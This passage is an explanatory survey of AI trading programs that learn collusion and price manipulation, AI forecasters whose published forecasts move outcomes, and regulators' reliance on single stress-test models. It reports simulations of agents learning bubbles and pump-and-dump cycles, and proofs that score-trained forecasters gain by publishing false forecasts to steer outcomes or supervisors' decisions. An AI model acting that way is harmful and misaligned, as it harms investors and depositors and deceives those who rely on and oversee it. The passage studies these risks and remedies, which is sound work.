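At first the programs trade mostly at random. Large trades pay well against random opponents, so every program learns to make them. Once they all do, the price moves strongly towards the true value and profits fall, which lowers the scores for large trades. From occasional random choices, the programs then learn that smaller trades earn more after a moderate price move. Smaller trades lead to another moderate move, so the same situation recurs and the preference for them strengthens. After a strong price move, large trades still have the higher score, and the programs return to them for a time. This pattern works like a threat of punishment, even though no program has information about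 who else is trading or why its profits change.

### Profits from a learning bias

The threat stops working when noise trading is heavy, but the programs can still end up colluding. Suppose that noise traders move the price up or down by $10 with equal probability. If both speculators buy 4,000 contracts, each loses $24,000 when the noise pushes the price up and gains $56,000 when it pushes the price down. If both buy 3,000, each loses $12,000 when the price is pushed up and gains $48,000 when it is pushed down.

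The hot stove effect can make a program give up large trades for good after a few heavy losses. Lucky gains don't cause a similarly lasting error, because the program keeps making a trade that has paid well, and later results correct the trade's score. This effect hurt the investors in the fund simulation, but it helps the speculators here, because each program that gives up large trades leaves more profit for the others.

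Dou and colleagues call collusion through the learned threat "artificial intelligence" and collusion through the learning bias "artificial stupidity". *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) shows profits above the competitive level when noise is low or high, but not in between. At moderate levels, there is probably too much noise to detect a rival's extra purchases and too little to distort the scores. Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that profits in some of the simulated markets were almost as high as a full cartel's.

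Under both mechanisms, higher profits went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger gaps between price and true value. Both kinds of collusion were stronger with fewer speculators. Reducing noise strengthened collusion based on the threat of punishment but weakened collusion based on bias. Giving future profits more weight also strengthened the first kind, but made little difference to the second, which does not rely on future punishment. A regulator therefore can't simply make prices easier to read, since this would help ordinary investors but could also help trading programs detect cheating and so keep colluding.

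### Buying now to sell to trend followers

Collusive speculators make prices respond too little to news, but in a later study by the same three economists, AI speculators make prices respond too much. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the study as research on how such speculators could manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The paper, which Dou (2026) presented as *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, also includes arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a mispriced asset but have limited means to do so.

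Goldstein calls the programs in the earlier study reactive because they adjust to past results. The new programs have a planning module that predicts how a trade will change the market in later periods.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $100. Its price rises by $1 for every million shares investors buy, net of sales, and each day's trades all take place at that day's closing price. On Tuesday, trend followers buy 1.5 million shares for each $1 the price rose on Monday. Before trading starts on Wednesday, an earnings report confirms that the share is worth only $100, so the price immediately drops back to $100 and the trend followers stop buying.

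| Day | Speculator | Trend followers | Closing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Buys 4 million | No trades | $104 |
| Tuesday | Sells 4 million | Buy 6 million | $106 |
| Wednesday | No trades | No trades | $100, after an earnings report |

The trend followers lose $36 million. The speculator gains $8 million of that, and the other $28 million goes to investors who happened to sell above $100.

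On Monday, the speculator pays $16 million more for the shares than they are worth, and on Tuesday sells them for $24 million more than they are worth. A program that judged trades only by their immediate results would learn to avoid Monday's purchase. With ρ at 0.95, the purchase scores −16 + 0.95 × 24 = $6.8 million, so a program that looks one day ahead learns to buy.

The speculator profits only if the trend followers react strongly enough. If they bought only half a million shares for each $1 rise, Tuesday's price would be $102 and the speculator would lose $8 million. This fits the planning study, in which the AI speculators turned to creating bubbles when feedback trading was strong. They also learned to do the reverse, pushing a price too low and profiting from the recovery.

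### What the 1990 theory already explained

In the 1950s Milton Friedman argued that speculators who destabilize a market must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money and disappear. J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann challenged this in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990). In their model, speculators who receive good news buy more than the news justifies, because they expect trend followers to buy next. Better-informed traders can therefore make prices less accurate and still profit. The paper cites Soros, who described buying shares in conglomerates during the 1960s boom because he expected other investors to follow.

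The speculators in the 1990 model are each too small to move the price, so they don't need to coordinate. The AI speculators are few and large, and Dou identifies two obstacles to their cooperation. Once a large bubble has formed, each has an incentive to sell immediately instead of following a plan for everyone to sell gradually. And if one of them keeps a bubble from growing large, the others have little means of punishing it. The programs still learned to build bubbles and coordinate their selling, using a more elaborate version of the price-based threat. Previously, economists could assume that such a scheme required people to talk to one another, which leaves evidence.

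### A single trader can be enough

A trader can sometimes manipulate a price without partners or trend followers. Large orders usually move a price less per share than small ones. Suppose buying one unit raises the price by $1, but trading nine units at once moves it by only $3, the square root of nine. A trader buys one unit a day for nine days, which raises the price from $100 to $109, then sells all nine together, which lowers it to $106. If each trade takes place halfway between the prices before and after it, the trader pays $940.50 and receives $967.50, a profit of $27. If the price moved in proportion to the size of the order, the final sale would return it to $100 and the trader would make no profit.

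*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether an AI trader could find strategies of this kind from a limited amount of simulated data. It compared the trader with a method that already had the correct equations for the market and used the same amount of data to estimate their parameters. At moderate volatility, the AI trader found profitable manipulation and did better than the method with the equations. At low volatility, that method's estimates were accurate and it did better than the AI trader. At high volatility, neither found a profitable strategy.

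Even a simple AI trader can learn to move prices. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a network with only 162 parameters learned to repeatedly accumulate shares, push up the price and sell out. Its average return was 50% over 20 test runs. The cycle depended on a square-root relationship between order size and price, like the one in the example above.

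### The Bank of England's warnings

Hall imagined a large and capable trading program of this kind, called "Flo", that predicts other traders' behaviour instead of estimating what assets are worth. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the biggest profits and start amplifying any shock. Its managers might not notice on normal days, because the behaviour would appear only when a shock arrived.

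In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee similarly warned in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* that a model might learn that stress increases its opportunities for profit and act to make stress more likely. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* described this as a risk that bots would intentionally swing the market. A program could also make stress more likely without intending to. A program that earns the gap between buying and selling prices makes more money when the gap widens, as often happens under stress. If its own trades sometimes widen the gap, ordinary training will reward those trades.

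In November 2026 Hall again warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

Hall and the Committee reached these concerns by reasoning, and neither claimed to have seen a program behave this way. Hall called his 2024 analysis an extended thought experiment about future systems. He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator of firms that trade with their own money. The firms mostly used simple statistical methods, though most considered reinforcement learning promising. Nasdaq already has an order type based on reinforcement learning, but it adjusts how long certain orders wait and does not choose what to trade.

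### How far the simulations apply to real markets

The most obvious objection is that the programs need a lot of practice. The investors in the fund simulation played 500,000 rounds, which would take almost 2,000 years at one round per trading day but about 21 trading days at one per second. The objection is therefore strong for a pension fund but weak for a high-frequency trader, provided that the market stays similar over those 21 days. Firms can also train programs in a simulator. But a program that learned to avoid punishment there may not face it in the real market, because its rivals trained elsewhere and may react differently. Manipulation by a single trader avoids this problem, and Tsaknaki and colleagues found that learning it could take relatively little data.

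New speculators can also enter real markets. If a third joins the two cartel members in the earlier example and all three buy 3,000 contracts, the price rises to $109 and each earns only $9,000, half of what each member earned before. No speculator can then gain by changing only its own order, so the order size that required restraint from two speculators is the ordinary competitive one for three. Dou and colleagues keep the number of speculators fixed during each simulation. This is reasonable if few firms have the data and technology to compete, but less so if high profits attract others.

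Results also depend on how the programs learn. Most studies of reinforcement learning in economics and finance, including the one by Dou and colleagues, use a simple form of Q-learning with a table of scores, according to *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025). Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that collusion can also arise when the programs' estimates become statistically linked, but whether this happens depends on the settings of their model. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of learning rates and exploration rates, but their result comes from Q-learning, and a trading firm may use a very different learning method.

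Goldstein argues that simulations of AI traders are more credible than laboratory experiments on people, because the programs have no awareness of being in a laboratory. This answers only part of the objection, since a program with the same learning rule may still learn something different in a real market, which has other participants and changes over time. He also notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check the simulations against actual trading.

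### When nobody intended the manipulation

US antitrust law bans agreements to restrain competition, and enforcement relies on evidence of communication or shared intent. Programs that separately learn to hold back provide no evidence of either. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. That is a fair objection to the word, but the cost to other traders is the same whatever the behaviour is called. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour because the legal definition would exclude what they found. The learning bias is the hardest case for a regulator, since each program merely trades less than it profitably could, and it would be odd to require a firm to trade more.

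Pushing up a price to sell to trend followers is closer to what manipulation law already covers. The main US rules generally require proof that a person acted with purpose, intent or at least recklessness. Prosecutors could show that Navinder Sarao placed orders he meant to cancel, but a firm that told its program only to maximize profit may have had no plan to mislead anyone. The EU and UK rules on market abuse are broader, because regulators don't have to prove intent to penalize trades that give misleading signals or produce an artificial price. The legal gap is wider for collusion than for manipulation, and wider in the US than in Europe.

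Over time, a firm also finds it harder to argue that it lacked intent. If it learns from its own tests that the program buys above the program's estimate of fair value and then sells to trend followers, continuing to run the program begins to look reckless. Hall holds managers responsible for what their programs do and suggests training the programs on the regulator's rule book. He adds that firms would have to check whether a program had learned to follow the rules or only to avoid being caught.

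In the herding experiments, LLM traders' written explanations did not always match their trades, so the explanations may not reveal a trader's purpose. A regulator could instead run the program in a simulated market with and without trend followers. If it buys an overpriced share only when they are present, its profit depends on raising the price so that they buy, whatever its designers intended. The regulator would need access to the program itself, because trading records would show only purchases followed by sales, as they would for an honest investor who changed their mind.

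## The AI forecaster whose forecast moves the outcome

The trading programs in those simulations profited by moving prices. An AI forecaster that never trades can also gain from moving an outcome, if its developers reward it for accuracy and people act on its forecasts. The risk grows with the forecaster's reputation, because people are more likely to act on forecasts they believe.

### How good AI forecasters have become

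The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and is now too small to distinguish from chance. People still had the four best individual scores.

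The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, on different questions. It adds that so many AI systems take the test that one may pass by luck. These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench, but they don't apply to the Metaculus contest, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

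Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems that lead these rankings.

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, as Epoch AI explains, so a system can score well by repeating the market price without adding any information. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a Vaticinus Research preprint covering 25 rounds of the benchmark, reports that leading LLMs added almost no information beyond the price of an actively traded contract, while superforecasters added about ten times as much in the one round with human data. An investor who trades on such an LLM's answer as if it independently confirmed the price is reacting to the same price twice.

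It is harder to say how many people act on AI forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays accounts of AI systems making money on Kalshi, Polymarket and the stock market, but those accounts come from the founders of the companies involved. In a 2025 survey by the broker eToro, more than one in ten retail investors said they used tools such as ChatGPT to choose or adjust their investments.

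The contests mostly test forecasts that have little effect on their outcomes. A bot that predicts the weather or football results well may do much worse at predicting a bank's failure when the bank's depositors see its forecast.

### An essay and a fall in share prices

A recent forecast that apparently moved prices came from people. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, which publishes a popular finance newsletter, released an essay called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes it as a memo from an imagined June 2028, when AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. In the scenario, companies spend the wages they save on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. AI agents also find ways to avoid Visa and Mastercard fees. Citrini wrote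 in the introduction that "this is a scenario, not a prediction", according to Digital Today.

On Monday IBM fell 13%, its largest one-day drop since 2000. DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone each lost at least 6%, and Uber, Visa and Mastercard at least 4%, according to The Edge Singapore. The S&P 500 lost 1%.

These falls are well documented, but their cause is not. TheStreet Pro called the essay the primary reason for the selling. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report on the same day's trading, does not mention the essay. Choe attributes the fall to an increase in planned US tariffs from 10% to 15% and to existing fears about companies that AI might hurt. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a work of fiction may have caused part of the dip.

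Some of the largest falls had other plausible causes. Anthropic announced on the same Monday that its Claude Code tool could modernise code written in COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers. The security company CrowdStrike fell 9.8% after Anthropic released a tool that looks for security flaws in software. Lenders to software companies had been falling for weeks, which may help to explain the falls in KKR and Blackstone.

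DoorDash, Visa and Mastercard are better evidence of the essay's influence. They have little to do with COBOL or computer security, tariffs affect them less directly than importers, and the essay described how AI agents could take away their income. But investors may have been ready to sell before they read it. Fortune (2026) reports that another essay warning office workers about AI had already drawn 85 million views that month. According to Oninvest, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said that readers were already worried and that their anxiety peaked when the essay described a worst case.

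*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of share prices around these dates, doesn't settle the question. The three days it measures, centred on 24 February, include the tariff news and Anthropic's announcement as well as the reaction to the essay. Trading volume roughly doubled among both the technology service companies in the study and the comparison companies, which suggests that the whole market was unsettled.

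The essay's forecast was not strongly self-fulfilling. It concerned jobs and loan defaults in 2028, which a one-day fall in DoorDash's shares does little to cause. Citrini reportedly held no short positions in DoorDash or American Express, so it had less to gain from the falls than Aschenbrenner's fund had from the boom it predicted. Within days Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal. It noted that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and argued that replacing office workers on this scale would raise the price of computing power until people became cheaper again.

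The essay gave no probability for its scenario, so nobody can score it. AI forecasters do give probabilities, and their developers use scores to train them.

### When no correct forecast exists

The 1954 theorems guarantee that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds smoothly to what the forecaster publishes. Simon wrote about election polls, which may persuade some voters to support the likely winner and others to support the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts. They assumed that the forecaster could make a correct private forecast, and asked whether a public forecast could also be correct.

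The guarantee fails if the reaction is abrupt. Suppose a central bank successfully rescues any bank whose published chance of failure is 50% or more, and every other bank fails. No forecast is then correct, because a bank given a chance of 50% or more survives and a bank given a lower chance fails. A forecaster that learns from each result will alternate between 0% and 100% forever, as in an example that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner published with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic in 2020.

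Even when a correct forecast exists, the 1954 result guarantees only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

### Retraining until the model settles

In practice, developers retrain a model when its data change. The 2020 paper, which founded the study of performative prediction, established when this process settles down. It starts by defining a model's performative risk:

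PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's parameters, Z is a case with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for bad predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arise when people act on the model with parameters θ. In ordinary machine learning, the model's predictions don't affect the data, so D doesn't depend on θ.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data produced by its own deployment. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model, so stability is the machine-learning version of a fixed point.

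Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε (epsilon) is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ (gamma), measures how sharply the penalty rises on either side of the best parameters. β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Retraining moves the model less when the loss is sharply curved and more when the data are sensitive. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if this number is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero with repeated retraining.

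The forecast p is the only parameter for the bank whose chance of failure is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. With a squared-error loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so each retraining at least halves the error, as in the opening section. For f(p) = 1 − p, ε is 1, so the condition fails and the forecasts never settle.

In such a case, developers can sometimes make retraining converge by keeping old data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining converges for a wider class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions of a model as well as the latest one. If the forecaster facing f(p) = 1 − p sets each new forecast to the average of the outcomes that followed its last two, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.63, 0.56 and 0.41, and they gradually approach the correct value of 0.5.

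A forecaster can converge on a bad outcome. The first bank's forecaster settles at 0.4, where it is perfectly accurate but has doubled the failure rate. A lender can get stuck in the same way. If its model predicts that an applicant may default, the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The next version of the model is trained on those defaults, and retraining stops when the predictions match the default rate they helped cause.

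The theory also assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way. Depositors who have just lived through a run probably react faster to the next warning, so a model that was stable before the run may not be stable afterwards.

### A score that rewards steering

Retraining treats each set of outcomes as given, but a forecaster that maximises its score can do better by also accounting for how its forecast changes the outcome.

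The Brier score is a common penalty for probability forecasts. It equals (y − p)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. If the true probability of failure is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. A forecaster that can't influence q can reduce only the second term, so it does best by reporting p = q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts as long as they don't affect the outcome.

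For the first bank, q is 0.2 + 0.5p, and the expected penalty simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Penalty for uncertainty | Penalty for error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The only honest forecast is 0.4, but a forecast of 0 gets the best score. The forecaster calms depositors by announcing that the bank is completely safe, and this makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the score more than the forecast's error lowers it.

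This lie halves the failure rate, but the same score can reward a lie that raises it. If the bank is slightly weaker, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 0.6. The expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest when the forecaster reports 1. Announcing certain failure raises the true chance of failure from 60% to 80%. The score ignores what happens to the depositors and rewards false comfort or false alarm depending only on which makes the outcome more predictable.

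### How large the error can be

A different proper scoring rule would not remove the problem. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one, even when the forecast's influence is weak enough for retraining to converge. They also showed that if the reaction f is drawn at random from a wide range of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. This second result does not cover cases where the best-scoring forecast lies at an extreme, such as 0 or 1.

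They then limited how far the forecast can be from the truth. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most

L × |p − 0.5|

where L is the steepest slope of f. For the first bank, L is 0.5 and p is 0, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. A forecaster with little influence can therefore gain only from small lies. But the limit applies to one forecast at a time, and even a small error matters if a regulator acts whenever a forecast crosses a fixed line.

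Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear reactions. The straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. The reactions were not based on any real market, so the simulations show only that noticeable errors do not require an unusual reaction.

With two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes become very uneven. In the researchers' example, an expert stands to win millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. An AI model trained with such a rule might learn very little about the low-stakes cases. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

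Even a forecaster limited to honest forecasts can have a reason to steer if it has several to choose from. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if published. The Brier score is equally good at 10% and 90%, since the outcome is fairly predictable at both, and worse at 60%. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but the score gives it no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though a run is much less likely at 10%.

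### Valid forecasts and what they leave out

Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can always find valid forecasts, however abruptly people react to them. The forecaster works through a long series of cases and, after each outcome, corrects any systematic error it has made so far, both overall and within chosen groups, such as small banks or banks with many uninsured deposits. For a new case, it picks one of its past forecasting rules at random.

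The random choice handles abrupt reactions. For the central bank that rescues at 50%, the forecaster can publish 49% half the time and 50% the other half. Half the banks then fail, which is close to the average forecast. But none of the banks given a 50% forecast fail, so the forecasts are valid only under tests that group nearly equal forecasts together.

Perdomo himself stresses a larger gap, that valid forecasts may be useless. The S-shaped reaction from the opening section has fixed points at about 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. A forecaster that gives every such bank a 50% chance of failure is valid, because half of them fail. It also has the worst expected Brier penalty of any forecast for these banks, 0.25, compared with about 0.06 at either of the other fixed points. Depositors cannot use its forecasts to distinguish the banks that will fail, because the forecasts themselves have made each bank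 equally likely to fail or survive.

The method also needs a lot of data. With 100 groups, Perdomo's formula gives 95% confidence that the error (weighted by group size) is at most about 0.21 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.02 after a million. Actual errors may be much smaller than these limits. A credit-card company could collect a million outcomes, but banking panics are too rare for a forecaster to do the same.

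### Withholding the forecast or tying it to a decision

If publishing forecasts gives an AI an incentive to steer the outcome, one remedy is to score only the forecasts that nobody sees. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed this for AI "oracles", systems that answer questions but take no other action. The operator withholds a random share of the answers and rewards the AI only for those. Since a withheld answer can't influence the outcome, the AI again does best by answering honestly.

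The AI then predicts what would happen without its forecast. If the first bank has a 20% chance of failing when depositors hear nothing, the AI forecasts 20%. Once the operator publishes that number, the chance rises to 30%. The forecast is useful to a reader who keeps it private and does nothing that affects the bank. But if a supervisor acts on it, the forecast can again change the outcome it predicts.

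Decision-makers often want a forecast for each action they might take, which is more useful than a single probability. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing if it gets an emergency loan and a 90% chance if it doesn't, and the supervisor lends only if the forecast shows that the loan would help. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the supervisor makes the loan, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it instead claims the bank is 95% likely to fail even with the loan, the supervisor refuses. The forecaster is then scored on its correct 90% forecast, and its expected penalty is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. No one tests the false claim, because the supervisor never makes the loan.

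Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this incentive in 2010. Yiling Chen and colleagues later proposed that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random and give more weight to the scores of rarely chosen actions. If the supervisor takes the less promising action 10% of the time, multiplies its score by ten, and adjusts the other action's score to match, the forecaster can no longer gain by influencing the choice. But the supervisor must refuse a helpful loan one time in ten, which raises the bank's chance of failure from 30% to 36%. Refusing less often would do less harm, but the score would depend heavily on a few rare cases.

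Incentives to forecast honestly don't guarantee skill, either. Alexander writes that AI forecasters have yet to prove themselves on some tasks, including conditional forecasts such as the chance of a market crash if a particular party wins an election.

### Rewards that ignore the forecast's own effect

Developers can also leave the forecast's influence out of training. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast.

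The difference is easy to miss because two training methods can use the same published forecasts, outcomes and Brier score. Suppose one method moves the forecast slightly towards each outcome, up when a bank fails and down when it survives. For the first bank, these moves balance when the forecast is 0.4. The other method, reinforcement learning, tries different forecasts and keeps those that score best. It ends at 0 because forecasts of 0 get better scores.

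Training on questions about the past avoids the problem, since a new forecast cannot change an old result. A model gains an incentive to steer outcomes when developers reward it for live forecasts that people act on. A company that trains its model this way to keep it up to date could unintentionally teach it to steer.

A forecaster that holds outcomes fixed doesn't favor one honest forecast over another, but it still has to settle on one. With the S-shaped reaction, the starting forecast determines whether the bank ends up fairly safe or almost certain to fail. The developers have removed a bad motive, but they haven't given the forecaster a reason to favor the safer outcome, so somebody still has to check which outcome its forecasts produce.

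Competition can reduce the incentive too. Suppose depositors react to the average of ten published forecasts, so each forecaster controls only a tenth of the reaction. If each maximises its own score, they all report about 0.39, close to the honest 0.40. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets in which every trader is small.

This protection disappears in a monoculture, where all ten forecasters are copies of one model. A change in training then alters all ten forecasts at once, and a developer who rewards the forecasters' combined score pushes the forecasts back to 0. With ten forecasters, the market would appear to have healthy competition, even though a single model has all the influence.

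### Why past data cannot reveal the effect

A firm that wants to know how its forecasts will change a market might look for the answer in past prices. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that this can fail even in a very simple market, where

next price change = predictable part + b × A + noise

A is the amount people trade because of the forecast, and b is the effect of each unit of that trading on the price. Before the firm releases its forecaster, A is always zero, so b × A is zero whatever b is. Suppose the model predicts a rise of 1% and its users buy one unit. The price will rise by 1% if b is 0, by 1.5% if b is 0.5, and by 0.5% if b is −0.5. All three markets would have produced the same price history before the release, so the firm could not estimate b from that history even with another ten years of it.

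The history is also a poor guide to which model is best. Schmitt compares a bold forecaster that predicts the full size of each price move with a cautious one that predicts only a quarter of it. In this example, trading on the forecasts uses up the opportunity they identify. The table shows each forecaster's average squared error at different levels of adoption, calculated from Schmitt's formula.

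| Level of adoption | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (past data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The bold forecaster scores much better than the cautious one on past data. Once adoption passes about 0.44, the cautious one is more accurate because its users trade less and so disturb the price less. A benchmark that ranks forecasters on past questions would therefore put the wrong one first for a widely used service.

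The result is a warning about large-scale use, and ordinary back-tests can still be useful. Schmitt also proves that past data remain a good guide when the trading a forecast causes has little effect on the price. The problem therefore matters for a company whose chatbot gives the same answer to millions of investors, but not for a private investor with a few thousand dollars.

### Randomised exposure

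To measure b, somebody has to vary A for reasons unrelated to the market. Schmitt shows that if the variation is random, ordinary statistical methods can estimate b, with an error that shrinks as the experiment grows. The same approach could have settled the argument about Citrini. If the authors had chosen at random which of several similar companies to name, the difference in share prices between the companies named and those left out would have measured the essay's effect, whatever was happening to tariffs.

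An AI company could run such an experiment by publishing forecasts for a random half of a list of shares each day. Showing the forecasts to a random half of its users would not work for this purpose, because both halves trade at the same price. If the forecasts move a share by 0.1% on average and its price normally varies by 2% a day, a standard calculation calls for about 6,300 observations in each group. With 50 shares, this would take about a year. (The calculation assumes that the company first removes market-wide movements, and that investors don't sell unpublished shares to buy published ones.)

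An experiment run over a year of mostly calm trading would measure the effect of forecasts in calm markets. The effect is likely to be larger in a crisis, when there are fewer buyers and more people are looking for a reason to sell, but a crisis is too short for an experiment of this size. The effect of forecasts on bank runs is even harder to measure, because a supervisor cannot publish random failure forecasts for real banks to see how depositors react. Estimates have to come from simulations or from past panics, which involved different depositors and different forecasts.

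## When the regulator relies on one model: bank stress tests and AI supervision

Every June the Federal Reserve publishes forecasts of how much capital each of the largest US banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. It uses them to set how much capital each bank must hold. The recession almost never happens, so nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes. Banks still react to them, because a higher requirement limits how much they can lend or pay to shareholders.

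### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve ran its first stress test in 2009, during the financial crisis, and Congress made the test a legal requirement the following year. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) reports that the tested banks have since more than doubled their capital ratios, adding over $1 trillion of common equity. Other new rules also pushed capital up, so the increase isn't due to the test alone.

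Each test starts from a scenario with 28 variables, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden shock to market prices. The Fed's models then project each bank's losses and revenue. For loans, the basic calculation is

projected loss = chance of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

Suppose a bank has $400 billion of loans. The models project that 12% of them will default and that the bank will lose half of what those borrowers owe, which comes to $24 billion. They also project $8 billion of trading losses and $17 billion of revenue after expenses, so the bank's capital falls by $15 billion, from $60 billion to $45 billion. If its risk-weighted assets (assets counted according to how risky they are) stay at $500 billion, its capital ratio falls from 12% to 9%.

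Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo by Fed staff, give the formula for the resulting requirement, the stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

If the bank plans to pay $2.5 billion in dividends, or 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. The buffer is never less than 2.5%. The bank has to hold it on top of a 4.5% minimum, and the biggest banks also have to hold a surcharge. A bank that uses part of its buffer faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

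Small changes in the model can greatly change how much capital a bank must hold. If the model put the default rate at 10% instead of 12%, the bank would have a buffer of 2.7% and could hold $4 billion less capital against the same loans.

### Why banks follow the model

Suppose office loans and car loans would both lose 8% in a real recession, but the Fed's models project losses of 4% on office loans and 10% on car loans. A bank that moves $1 billion from car loans to office loans cuts its projected losses by $60 million and its required capital by about as much. If capital costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the move saves $6 million a year. The bank could then charge office borrowers 0.6 percentage points less and earn the same profit, although its loans are no safer.

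Cheaper credit may then raise office prices and reduce defaults, as in Soros's account of house prices. When the Fed re-estimates its models on the new data, the low projected loss looks right.

Every tested bank faces the same models, so they all have a reason to move towards the same loans, even if they disagree about the risk. The stress test resembles Value-at-Risk limits in this respect, except that the supervisor writes the model as well as the rule. A bank already at the 2.5% floor has no such incentive, because lower projected losses would not reduce its requirement further.

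### Ten models or one

Suppose ten banks each have $100 billion of loans and hold just enough capital to cover the losses they project. In a severe recession, office loans will lose 10% and other loans 5%. Every model predicts the loss on other loans correctly, but is equally likely to put the loss on office loans at 7% or 13%. Banks with the low estimate hold $60 billion of office loans, and banks with the high estimate hold $20 billion.

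The table compares two groups of ten banks. In the first group, each bank uses its own model, and the models err independently, five too high and five too low. In the second, all ten banks follow a single supervisory model that gives the low estimate.

| | Ten separate models | One model that understates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Office loans | $400 billion | $600 billion |
| Banks short of capital | 5 | 10 |
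| Total shortfall | $9 billion | $18 billion |
| Spare capital at the other banks | $3 billion | None |

Using a single model doesn't change the average shortfall, which is $9 billion either way, because half the time the model would give the high estimate and leave every bank with capital to spare. But it raises the chance that all ten banks are short at once from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2.

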